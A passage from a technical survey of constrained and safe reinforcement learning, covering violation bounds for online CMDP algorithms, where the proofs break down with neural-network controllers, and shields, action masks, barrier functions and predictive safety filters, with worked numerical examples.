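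A full-capacity day exceeds the limit by 0.25, and a lean day is 0.75 below it. If λ changes in proportion to these amounts, the controller settles into a cycle of three full-capacity days and one lean day. The average cost is 0.75, which equals the limit, so the violation with cancelling stays close to zero. Strong violation (hard violation applied to each policy's expected cost) is 187.5 over 1,000 days and grows in proportion to time. The best policy is the average of the four daily policies, which the controller never runs on any single day.

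One solution is to make the limit a constraint in the optimisation instead of penalising violations. Stradi and colleagues choose each policy from the occupancy measures that satisfy the limit under low estimates of the costs. The policy can then exceed the real limit only by about the error in the estimates, and these errors add up to order √T. This bound on strong violation holds for random costs from a fixed distribution, even if no policy stays strictly below the limit, but the algorithm has to solve a constrained problem in every episode. Zhu and colleagues also bound strong violation at order √T, for constraints that change arbitrarily, provided some policy satisfies all of them and the agent sees the whole cost function after each episode.

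### A safety margin that shrinks with experience

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) keeps the Lagrange multiplier on the constraints but stops it from oscillating. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, bounds strong violation by a constant, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes the Slater condition but doesn't need a known safe policy.

FlexDOME adds a reward for random choices, with a weight τ that shrinks over time. This makes the response to the price gradual. In the example, if τ is 0.1 and the controller always stays lean after a backlog, a price of about 0.39 makes it choose full capacity on three mornings out of four. FlexDOME also shrinks the multiplier slightly at each update:

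λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(estimated cost + margin − limit),

where η is the step size. The result is kept between zero and a fixed maximum. Together, these changes give the problem a single stable solution in each episode, and the proof tracks how far the current policy and price are from it.

That solution differs slightly from the true optimum because of the added terms, and the agent reaches it only approximately. The safety margin has to cover both errors. For each episode, the proof shows that

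overspend ≤ [distance from the stable solution + bias from τ − margin]₊.

In the tightening methods described earlier, the margins only had to match the errors in total. With strong violation, spare margin in one episode can't make up for a shortage in another, so the margin has to shrink no faster than the slowest-shrinking error:

| Source of error in episode t | Rate | Relative size at t = 1,000,000 |
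|---|---|---|
| Starting far from the solution | t^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Finite step size | t^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Limited data | t^(−1/6) | 0.1 |
| Bias from τ | t^(−1/6) | 0.1 |

Zuo and colleagues set the margin in episode t at order t^(−1/6), with a logarithmic factor to cover the error from limited data. Once the margin exceeds all the errors, the bound on overspending is zero. But the margin also reduces the reward in every episode, and it takes a million episodes to shrink to a tenth of its initial size. The lost reward over T episodes is of order T^(5/6), or about 100,000 over a million episodes, ignoring constants.

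The "near-constant" violation may still be very large. The proof works only after the margin has fallen below half of the Slater margin, and it assumes the worst possible violation in every episode before then. With five steps per episode and all other factors in the formula set to 1, this phase lasts about two million episodes and could add ten million to the total violation.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. Its violation per episode stayed near zero, while two other primal-dual algorithms oscillated and their strong violation kept growing. Removing the added terms brought the oscillations back. But the researchers multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious, so the experiment supports the damping method but doesn't test the margin the theorem requires.

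### Staying within the limit in every episode

An agent needs to start with a known safe policy to keep its expected cost within the limit in every episode, including the first. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) assume that the agent knows such a policy and an upper bound on that policy's cost. The losses may change arbitrarily, but the transitions must stay fixed and the costs must come from one fixed distribution.

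The agent explores by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between the baseline and a new policy. Suppose the baseline uses full capacity on 65% of mornings and costs 0.65, a margin of 0.10. The agent wants to try full capacity every morning, and its pessimistic estimate of the cost is 1.00. It can use the new policy with probability 2/7, because

5/7 × 0.65 + 2/7 × 1.00 = 0.75.

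As the estimates improve, the agent can run good policies more often. The guarantee covers every episode with high probability because it holds as long as the true costs and transitions stay within the estimated error ranges.

A small baseline margin makes exploration slow. In the example, staying lean all day incurs no cost and has a margin of 0.75. If the agent knew this, it could use the new policy with probability 3/4 instead of 2/7. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore looks for a better baseline before it tries to reduce its losses. It repeatedly picks the policy that would have the largest margin if costs were as low as the data allow, and tests it by mixing it with the original baseline. The search stops once a baseline's guaranteed margin is at least half the largest margin that still seems possible.

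If d is the margin of the original baseline and ρ the largest margin of any policy, the regret bound falls from order √T/d to order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

With a million episodes, d = 0.10 and ρ = 0.75, the reduction is from 10,000 to about 1,350, leaving out other factors. The search can still be long. In the two-decision example, the bound on its length is about 1,700 days, before constants and logarithmic factors.

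Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can avoid the 1/(dρ) term. In their construction, two untested actions look the same, but one has a large margin and the other breaks the limit. A baseline with margin d lets the agent try them with a probability of only about d/ρ per episode, and each trial provides information of order ρ². The agent therefore gains information of order dρ per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the actions apart. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is 1,000 episodes spent mostly on the baseline.

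A baseline could be a conservative hand-written controller. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rule-based driver that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits. They also consider an agent that knows a safe policy but not its cost, which can estimate the cost conservatively and still avoid violations. If the agent knows neither, it has to find a safe policy by trial, and the total violation is bounded by a constant instead of zero.

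### Linear models of large state spaces

The bounds so far depend on the number of states. If each of ten regions has 100 possible backlog levels, there are 100^10 states, and an agent would never visit most of them. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) replaces the table of states with a linear model. Of the fully proved results in this section, this one comes closest to covering a learned function approximator.

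The agent describes each state-action pair with m known numbers, called features. The loss, the cost and the probability of every possible next state must be weighted sums of these features, so the expected future cost under any policy is too. The agent can represent that expected cost exactly with m weights per step, and estimate the part that depends on the unknown transitions by least squares. It can also measure how well its past data cover each combination of features, and so calculate the likely error even for a state it has never visited. A neural network has no such guarantees, as the next section explains.

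One remaining difficulty is that the agent uses the same data to choose its value estimates and to check them, so the error bounds must hold for every estimate the algorithm could produce. This requires looser bounds, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the largest possible multiplier. With an exponential weight on past violations, that logarithm could grow in proportion to T and make the bounds useless. Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier at T^8, which limits the logarithm to about 110 for a million episodes. They prove that, with high probability, the multiplier never reaches the cap, so the cap doesn't weaken the penalty on violations.

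An earlier algorithm also mixed some randomness into each policy to keep the penalty weight stable, but this made the set of possible estimates much more complex and limited the bounds to order T^(3/4). Yu and colleagues instead subtract a varying amount from the running total of violations, much as the convex method without Slater's condition does. Their algorithm's regret and hard violation are both of order √T, even if losses and costs change arbitrarily, as long as some policy satisfies the constraint in every episode.

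The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it includes a term of order m³H⁴, where m is the number of features and H is the number of steps per episode. With ten features and 24 steps, this term is about 330 million before constants, which is more than the worst possible violation over a million episodes, 24 million. The computation per episode also grows with the number of past episodes, which is a problem for an agent that runs indefinitely. When costs can change arbitrarily, the agent must see the whole loss and cost functions after each episode, not just the values it experienced.

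In these theorems, even strong or hard violation is measured by a policy's expected cost, not the cost of an individual run. Over 1,000 days, the best policy in the data-centre example has no strong violation, while the oscillating controller has 187.5. Yet both use full capacity on about 750 days, and each time the bill is 1.00 against a limit of 0.75. The only difference is that the best policy chooses those days at random, while the oscillating controller follows a fixed cycle. The coin toss in MA-OPS has the same effect, because on some days the agent runs a policy that may break the limit.

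Setting the limit to zero would fix this for costs that are never negative, but no policy could then have an expected cost below the limit. That rules out FlexDOME and every method that starts from a baseline with slack. Yu and colleagues' algorithm still works if some policy has zero expected cost in every episode. If each collision costs 1, the algorithm's hard violation equals the expected number of collisions, and their bound allows that number to grow like √T.

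## Which steps of the proofs fail with neural networks

The proofs so far cover agents that either minimise a known expression exactly or can calculate how wrong their estimates might be. An agent that runs on a neural network usually does neither. Some steps of the proofs still hold almost unchanged despite the resulting errors, while others fail once the error passes a threshold.

### Errors that grow with the queue

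The drift-plus-penalty rule picks the action x with the lowest value of V·f_t(x) + Q(t)·g_t(x). Even with a formula, it isn't always possible to find the exact minimum, for instance when there are too many combinations of settings to compare. Neely allowed for this in *Universal Scheduling for Networks with Arbitrary Traffic, Channels, and Mobility* (2010), where he calls a rule C-approximate if the value for its chosen action is always within a constant C of the minimum.

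The proof needs exact minimisation only where it compares the chosen action with an alternative, so an approximate rule with error C adds C to each comparison. In the data-centre month, with V about 27 and a Slater margin ε of 0.10, an error of C = 10 raises the queue threshold from 271 to 371 and the bound that doesn't use the margin from 198 to 231. The guaranteed loss gap, (B + C)/V, rises from 0.01 to 0.38 per hour. A larger V would shrink the gap again but lengthen the queue. Neely notes in *Low Power Dynamic Scheduling for Computing Systems* (2011) that the long-run constraints still hold however large C is.

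A constant C becomes a stricter condition as the queue grows, because the score multiplies the constraint value by the queue length. With C = 10 and a queue of 1,000, the chosen action's constraint value can exceed that of the lean setting by at most 0.037 per hour. At a queue of 10,000, the limit is 0.0037. A network would therefore have to be more accurate at longer queues, although its training probably included few of them.

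It is more realistic to assume that the network's hourly cost can be too high by some amount a, whatever the queue length. The error in the score is then a·Q(t), and the comparison with the lean setting gives

expected drift ≤ B + V·F − (ε − a)·Q(t).

The queue threshold becomes (B + V·F)/(ε − a), which is also an upper bound on the average queue. The loss gap per hour is at most (B + a·Q̄)/V, where Q̄ is the average queue.

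| Growth rate a of the error | Queue threshold | Guaranteed loss gap per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 271 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 339 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 542 | 1.02 |
| 0.09 | 2,711 | 9.1 |
| 0.10 or more | None | None |

The hourly loss varies by at most 1, so the loss guarantee is already empty when a is half the Slater margin. The queue bound disappears when a reaches the full margin. If no action has any margin, even a tiny error of this kind removes the queue bound.

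For example, engineers might train the network on queues of up to 300, which is above the threshold of 271. A fault then holds the servers at full capacity for 40 hours, overspending by 0.75 each hour, and the queue grows from 271 to 301. The queue is now longer than any in training, and the network chooses settings that overspend by 0.05 per hour. The lean setting would underspend by 0.10 per hour, so a is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is more than the margin.

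The queue now grows by 0.05 every hour, moving further from the training data. After a year it reaches 739, and the price Q/V has risen from 11 to 28 without affecting the network's choices. The data centre exceeds its budget by 6.7% for as long as the controller runs. If the network saved 0.02 per hour at long queues instead, a would be 0.08 and the queue would slowly shrink. The behaviour therefore changes where a equals ε, which is also where the proof stops working.

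Such an excursion may be rare, because the drift is still downward at familiar queue lengths. But an event with a fixed chance per hour will almost surely happen eventually in a run with no end date, and this network never recovers from it. Retraining on the longer queues might help, though the proof doesn't cover retraining. A later section describes experiments on this feedback loop.

A network may choose good actions without minimizing the one-round expression. Reinforcement learning rewards it for results over many rounds, and the best action in the long run may score badly on that expression. The network can therefore outperform the formula and still have no queue guarantee.

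### The classical bound applied to learned controllers

Some papers apply the classical bound to a network without proving this step. *Splitwise* (Younesi, Najafabadi Samani and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to divide the work of running a language model between a small device, such as a phone, and cloud servers. Its theorem bounds the average queue of requests by (B + V·g*)/ε, where g* is the lowest achievable cost. According to the proof sketch, the policy learns to minimise drift because drift is part of its reward. But including drift in the reward doesn't determine how close training gets to the minimum, and the theorem has no term for the difference.

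The printed reward formula also seems to conflict with the theorem. V multiplies the drift instead of the cost, and it falls from 10 towards 0.1 as the queue lengthens. With the paper's settings, the weight on queue growth is about 37 with 10 requests waiting but only 8 with 50, the length the paper labels critical. The reward would therefore give the network less incentive to clear the queue when it is dangerously long. The code may differ from the formula, since the drift term helped in tests. The full system was stable at 8.5 requests per second, while a version without the drift term became unstable at 6.

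*Lyapunov-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Edge Inference Empowered by Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (Stylianopoulos, Merluzzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network for only part of the minimisation. In the paper, wireless devices send data to a server for classification. The neural network chooses how much to compress the data and how to set a panel that reflects the radio signals, and a formula then gives the exact best transmission power for those choices. The combined score can still be far from the minimum if the neural network picks a poor compression level.

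### Duality over policies and over weights

A CMDP is a linear problem in the occupancy measures of the previous section, but it need not be convex in a network's weights. Averaging the weights of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) showed that the duality gap is zero if the agent may use any policy and the Slater condition holds. The duality gap is the difference between the best reward under the constraints and the value of the penalised problem with the best multipliers. The proof relies on the fact that for any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and costs are exactly the averages of theirs.

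For networks, the size of the gap depends on how well they can imitate an arbitrary policy. Let ν be a number such that for every policy, some setting of the weights comes within ν of it in every state, adding up the differences in probability over all actions. Let γ be the discount factor, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If all rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the loss in value from using networks is at most

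(1 + λ)·ν/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, λ = 2 and ν = 0.01, the loss is at most 3, where the largest possible total is 100. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) contains a related result that depends on the quality of the approximation in a similar way.

The multiplier λ in this formula comes from a stricter problem, in which every limit is tighter by ν/(1 − γ). If no policy can meet the stricter limits, λ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. When the largest available margin is 0.10 per step, this happens once ν exceeds 0.10.

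Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet their condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, the best policy might run a region at full capacity three quarters of the time and at a lower capacity otherwise. A network that outputs a single bell curve can't represent this policy and would often choose capacities in between.

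Their convergence theorem also assumes that training comes within a fixed distance of the best possible weights for every multiplier, which no general theorem establishes for deep networks. Their experiment used a table of states, with an agent on a grid that had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap nearly vanished when an exact path-finding algorithm chose the policy, and shrank more slowly when the agent took single learning steps. Merging neighbouring states into blocks widened the gap, and with very coarse blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

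### A correct multiplier without a correct policy

Even a zero duality gap doesn't determine which policy the agent should use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a patrol task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Flipping a coin between the two available moves solves the task exactly.

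In the penalised version, a step at the base earns 1 point, and a step at the first or second site earns λ_1 or λ_2. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as possible, which leaves too little time for the sites. If λ_1 is above 1 and larger than λ_2, the agent stays at the first site forever. At the correct values, λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including one that never visits the second site.

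The two-decision data-centre controller had the same difficulty at a multiplier of 0.5, and the methods described there avoided it by preventing the oscillation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the oscillation part of the deployed policy. The policy takes the multipliers as extra inputs and is trained on many values of them. In deployment, each multiplier rises after a shortfall and falls after a surplus, so the policy keeps switching between behaviours. They prove that the long-run average constraints hold with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best by at most a constant times the step size.

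This guarantee holds only while the multipliers keep changing. An operator who freezes the controller after a week of good test results may freeze it while it is ignoring one of the sites. Ordinary primal-dual training, which adjusts the policy and multipliers together, must also keep running, and it reacts slowly because the policy has to relearn its behaviour at every switch. In one run, the policy took about 8,000 ten-step rollouts to respond after a multiplier crossed 1, and the temporary violations grew in the meantime.

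The theorem also assumes that the policy is optimal for every multiplier it receives. A long shortfall can push a multiplier beyond the range used in training, which creates the same problem as an unfamiliar queue length. In a larger test with four sites, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements, but the policy was a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped functions, which is much simpler than a deep network.

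*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running constraint total to the state and adjusts the reward as that total changes. The proof relies on these adjustments staying bounded to control both regret and violation. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues gave a reward of minus infinity after any breach of the budget. This aims at a stricter guarantee, but the agent must then estimate unbounded values.

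### Confidence bounds

Optimistic and pessimistic estimates work only if the agent can calculate how large its errors could be. With a table, it can do this from the number of visits to each state, and with the linear model of Yu and colleagues, from the features in its past data. A deep network learns its own features, which change as it trains, so neither calculation applies. It also isn't clear which earlier states are similar enough to the current one to count as visits to it.

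A bound that covers every function the network could represent can be proved, but it is far too loose. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings. For costs between 0 and 1, the standard bound for that many candidates requires about 1.1 billion independent samples to guarantee that the average error on new data is within 0.1 of the average error in training. This guarantee covers only the average error, while an exploration bonus requires a bound on the error in a particular state.

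Theorists have better bounds for extremely wide networks, which behave like linear models because their features barely change during training. These bounds don't extend to deep networks in general. Engineers often train several networks and treat their disagreement as an estimate of the error. Disagreement can be a useful warning, but networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer in an unfamiliar state.

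If the estimated error is too small, the agent can exceed the cost limit while exploring. In the earlier MA-OPS example, the baseline has an expected cost of 0.65 and the limit is 0.75. If a network estimates the highest plausible cost of a new policy at 0.85, the agent uses that policy in half of all episodes and the baseline in the other half. If the new policy's true cost is 1.00, the expected cost per episode is 0.825, which is 10% over the limit.

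### Small policy updates

Another approach is to change the policy so little in each update that its cost can't rise much. Joshua Achiam and colleagues did this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an influential early method for training networks under constraints. Each update must stay inside a trust region, which means that the average difference between the old and new policies can't exceed a number δ. (The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.) The update must also satisfy an estimate of the constraint based on data from the old policy. Under these conditions, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

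d + √(2δ)·γ·A/(1 − γ)².

Here d is the limit. A is the largest difference, across all states, in expected future cost between following the old policy throughout and taking one action from the new policy before returning to the old one.

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400·A. With a limit of 10 and A = 0.1, the bound is 150. If each step costs between 0 and 1, this bound gives no information, because no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Keeping the possible excess over the limit below 1 for the same A would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

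The bound is loose mainly because of the factor (1 − γ)². A small change in the policy can lead the agent to different states, and the bound allows for this effect to build up over an effective horizon of 100 steps. It also allows for the worst extra cost at each of those steps, which multiplies the result by another 100. Real violations may be far smaller.

The excess doesn't accumulate from one update to the next, because each update targets the original limit. However, the practical algorithm estimates future costs with a network and solves a simplified version of the update, so it only approximately meets the theorem's conditions.

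### Learned safety certificates

A Lyapunov function can also certify that a policy is safe before the agent runs it. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a function L that gives each state an upper bound on the expected cost still to come. The starting state's bound can't exceed the limit on expected total cost. In every state, the cost of the current step plus the expected bound in the next state can't exceed the current bound. Adding up these inequalities over a run cancels the intermediate bounds, so the expected total cost stays within the limit. The agent can therefore check a policy one state at a time.

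The exact version starts from a safe baseline policy and divides the unused budget evenly over the expected number of steps. If the limit is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 3 and a run lasts 40 steps on average, each step is allowed an extra 0.05 of cost. The allowance in a state is then the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.05 for every step expected to remain. The agent finds the best policy that satisfies the inequality in every state, makes it the new baseline and repeats. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence is safe and at least as good as the one before.

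The neural version learns the remaining cost and the remaining number of steps from data. A further network then learns to imitate the constrained choices on a sample of states. An error in any of these networks can break the inequality. If it fails by e per step, the same sum gives

expected total cost ≤ limit + e × expected number of steps.

Chow and colleagues tested the neural version with limits of 1 and 5, in runs of up to 200 steps. Even with the limit of 5, an error of 0.025 per step could add up to 5 over 200 steps, doubling the permitted cost. They claim the neural version keeps the safety property only if the approximation errors are low, but they give no bound on those errors.

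Their test task was to cross a 25-by-25 grid while limiting the number of steps on obstacles. Once the networks had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe, while methods based on multipliers were more likely to break the constraint during training. The researchers started from a random policy to make the task harder, so these runs lacked the safe baseline that the proof requires. The networks broke the constraint early in training, which shows why the baseline matters. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one small task.

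### Guarantees that depend on prediction error

Some proofs avoid these difficulties by using the network only to make predictions. A regression oracle is any learning method that predicts a number, such as an action's cost, and improves as results come in. The guarantee depends on the oracle only through its total error, so in principle the oracle could be a deep network.

Guo and Liu (2024), in *Stochastic Constrained Contextual Bandits via Lyapunov Optimization Based Estimation to Decision Framework*, apply this idea to an agent that sees some information about each round before choosing from a finite set of actions. One oracle predicts the reward of each action and another predicts its cost. A formula then gives each action the score

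predicted reward − (Q/V) × predicted cost.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, and the lower another action's score, the less likely the agent is to try it. The oracles don't take the queue length as an input, so a long queue can't push them outside their training data. Their errors still matter more when the queue is long, because the formula multiplies them by Q/V.

Let U be the larger of the two oracles' total squared prediction errors over the run. Guo and Liu prove that regret and violation are both at most of order T^(3/4)·U^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. With a million rounds and U = 100, the typical prediction error is 0.01, but the bound is about 100,000, or 0.1 per round. A Slater margin of 0.5 reduces the bound to 40,000, while a margin of 0.1 doesn't improve it. The violation is again an expected total, so rounds under the limit can offset rounds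 over it.

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Karthik Sridharan and Seung Won Wilson Yoo (2025) use a regression oracle for the stricter goal of satisfying an unknown constraint in every round with high probability. Their regret bound also depends on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a learner that fits all its past data can still be wrong about a new input. This number can be very large for neural networks.

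It is largely unknown whether a deep network can keep U small. For a finite set of candidate functions, some oracles keep U on the order of the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the million-weight network above, that logarithm is about 22 million, which is more than the number of rounds in the example. U may be much smaller for a real network, but Guo and Liu's experiments don't test this because they used linear regression and boosted decision trees. Their theorem also requires that the oracle can represent the true reward and cost functions.

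Guo and Liu assume that each round's information comes from one fixed distribution and that the agent's actions don't affect it. These assumptions exclude a backlog that carries over from one hour to the next and a permanent change in electricity prices. If their formula still held after such changes, the increase in the violation bound would depend on how quickly the network relearned. Suppose each change causes errors of 0.5 for 400 rounds, which adds 100 to U. One change over the million rounds would raise the bound from 100,000 to about 119,000, and a hundred changes would raise it to about 317,000. If the network never adapted, both U and the bound would grow in proportion to T.

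An operator can at least estimate U during deployment by comparing each prediction with the observed cost, if the sensor's noise is known well enough to subtract. A sharp rise in U would show that the guarantee no longer applies, but only after the network had already made the errors.

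## Guarantees that hold whatever the network outputs

A designer can place a small component between the network and the equipment and prove a guarantee about that component alone, without having to bound the network's errors. The component checks each proposed action and blocks or changes any that could break the constraint. If the proof covers every action the network could propose, retraining can't invalidate it, provided that training leaves the component unchanged. But the component needs information about each action's effects, and the designer must find a source for it.

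### Blocking what the budget can't cover

An action mask is a list of the actions that the agent may not take in the current round. For a budget, making the list takes only a subtraction. Let R_t be the money left before round t, and block every action that costs more than R_t. If R_t is zero or more, the chosen action costs at most R_t, so

R_{t+1} = R_t − cost of the chosen action ≥ 0.

The starting budget isn't negative, so by induction the remaining budget is never negative. The agent therefore stays within its budget at every moment of every run, which is the strict guarantee that McMahan and Zhu ask for.

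The argument holds only if each action's cost is available to the mask before the agent acts and at least one action has zero cost. Otherwise the mask could block every action. Jeong and colleagues apply the proof to their simulated base stations, which meet both conditions because an active station uses a fixed amount of energy per slot and a station that is off uses none. They also limit handovers, in which a phone switches from one station to another. A phone that has used up its allowance can request only the station that last served it, which requires no handover.

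The data-centre controller meets neither condition, because each bill arrives after the setting is chosen and even the lean setting costs 0.65 per hour. The operator can work around this by assuming each setting will cost its maximum and reserving 0.65 for every remaining hour. In a 720-hour month, the reserve starts at 468, which leaves 72 of the 540 unreserved. The mask blocks any setting whose maximum cost would cut into the reserve for later hours, so the lean setting is always available and the same induction applies.

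A network that always outputs full capacity, at 1.50 per hour, would use 71.4 of the spare 72 in the first 84 hours. The data centre would then run lean for almost all of the remaining 26 days. The mask enforces the total but doesn't spread its use sensibly over time, so Jeong and colleagues leave that to the learned policy and its multipliers or virtual queues.

The proof fails if a bill exceeds its assumed maximum. Two agents that share a budget can also overspend together, because each may count the same remaining money and pass its own check. If the run has no end date, the reserve for all future hours is infinite, so the operator has to set a new budget for each month or week.

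### Shields built from a finite model

An agent can keep to a spending limit by checking how much money is left, but avoiding a collision requires looking further ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The paper's shield uses a finite model of the car and its surroundings to find the states from which the car can no longer avoid falling.

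The calculation treats the problem as a game against the environment. It starts with every state that isn't itself a disaster. It then deletes each state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. Each remaining state has at least one action that keeps the agent in the set, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only such actions, so an agent that starts in the set never leaves it.

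Suppose a car moves along a track of cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step before each move. At speed 4 with five cells left before the edge, the car is still on the track but can't stop in time, because even the hardest braking carries it forward 3, 2 and then 1 cells, a total of 6. The first pass of the calculation deletes the state with speed 2 and no cells left, the second deletes speed 3 with two cells left, and the third deletes speed 4 with five cells left. The shield would therefore block any action that led to that third state, which is three steps before the fall.

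A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards, however slowly the learner improves. The shield's model of the environment can be coarse and leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but it must include everything the real environment could do. If the model covers only dry tarmac and the road is icy, the shield will allow speeds at which the car can't stop in time.

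Someone also has to produce the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this step for a family of grid worlds by using software to read the rules out of the simulator, but a real road has no such rulebook. In one of the paper's tests, the agent can slip into lava, and the shield blocks actions whose calculated risk exceeds 0.01 or 0.001. The shielded agents still had a few accidents, while an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. Such a shield limits the accident rate, so an operator who accepts a risk of 0.001 per run could see about 1,000 accidents in a million runs.

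### Shields that learn their own model

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield can estimate them from experience. Suppose an agent has crossed a wet patch ten times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the slipping probability is zero, so a shield that relies on it would treat the patch as safe. But a patch with a 26% slipping probability would still produce ten clean crossings about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 crossings without a slip, and the agent risks slipping on each one.

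*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore learns a range for each probability and builds a shield that is safe for every value in the range. The guarantee holds with high confidence both during and after learning, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the ranges narrow. In the paper's experiments, shields built from a single estimate of each probability sometimes violated the safety requirement. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also allows shields to adapt to new data, but only if the learned model has a formal guarantee of accuracy.

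*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the policy together while the agent acts. This is close to what a continually learning agent needs, but the method assumes a finite list of states, advance knowledge of which transitions are possible, and an environment that doesn't change. If the road surface wears down over the years, for example, data from old crossings make the range narrower than it should be.

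In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) consider the opposite case, in which the agent knows where each move leads but not which places are safe. Their example is a Mars rover that starts in an area known to be safe, takes noisy safety measurements and uses them to infer which nearby places are safe. This requires a known limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. If the rover's cautious estimate at one spot is 0.5 above the safety threshold, and safety changes by at most 0.2 per metre, everything within 2.5 metres is safe. But if safety can actually change by 0.4 per metre, a spot 2.5 metres away could be 0.5 below the threshold.

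The rover must also be able to reach each new spot and return through safe terrain, so that it doesn't enter a crater with no safe way out. Murali and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, the rover never breaks the constraint. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, their method had no violations and found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method. The guarantee relies on the rover having a finite map and known movements, which a robot among people doesn't have.

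### Barrier functions and the approach to a wall

For continuous quantities such as distance and speed, engineers often use a control barrier function. Aaron Ames and colleagues set out the theory in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or more wherever the system may safely be. When time moves in steps, the filter permits an action only if

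h(next state) ≥ (1 − r)·h(current state),

where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. In continuous time, the condition is that h falls no faster than r·h per unit of time. After t steps, h is at least (1 − r)^t times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. If the network's proposal fails the test, the filter uses the nearest action that passes.

Suppose a robot is 10 metres from a wall, the network chooses how far it moves in each step, and h is its distance to the wall. With r = 0.2, the robot may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance per step. If the network outputs 5 metres at every step, the filter reduces the moves to 2 metres, then 1.6, then 1.28, so the robot slows down and never touches the wall.

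Now suppose the floor slopes and can carry the robot up to 0.1 metres further towards the wall in each step. The same filter then guarantees only that the next distance is at least 0.8d − 0.1. In the worst case, the robot hits the wall on the 14th step. If the engineer knows the 0.1 limit, the filter can allow for it by requiring

distance moved ≤ 0.2d − 0.1.

The next distance is then at least 0.8d again, so the original proof works. But if the true limit is 0.2, the margin covers only half of it, and the robot can again hit the wall on the 14th step.

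The corrected rule also works only if a safe next action always exists. At 0.3 metres from the wall, the formula gives −0.04, so the robot has to back away by at least 4 centimetres. If it can't reverse, no action passes the test. Stopping wouldn't help, because the slope could push a stationary robot into the wall. The proof therefore requires checking in advance that every state with h ≥ 0 has an action that meets the condition. Without this check, the filter may detect the danger only after no safe action remains.

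For a robot with momentum, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance is a better choice of h than the distance alone. At 6 metres per second, a robot that can slow by 1 metre per second every second needs 18 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from the wall, a crash is certain even though the distance is positive. Subtracting the stopping distance gives an h of −8. But if the brakes are 20% weaker than the model assumes, a robot that starts braking 18 metres from the wall still hits it at 2.7 metres per second.

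The stopping distance is easy to calculate for one robot and one wall, but a valid h is much harder to find for a system with many joints or a camera image as its input. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) note in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that the classical methods become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Many researchers therefore train networks as safety filters, which reintroduces errors that nobody can bound in advance.

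### Keeping an escape plan

A predictive filter replaces the search for h with a calculation at every step. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed one in *A Predictive Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control of Constrained Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2021). The filter looks for a plan several steps long that satisfies all the constraints and ends in a state where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, this state could be standing still on level ground. The filter picks a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the network's proposal and carries out only that action.

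If the model is exact and the filter has a plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can drop the action it has just taken and add one action from the known controller at the end. So the old plan still works even if the network proposes a terrible action or the software can't find a better plan in time. This guarantee depends on having a first plan, just as the safe online methods depend on having a safe first action.

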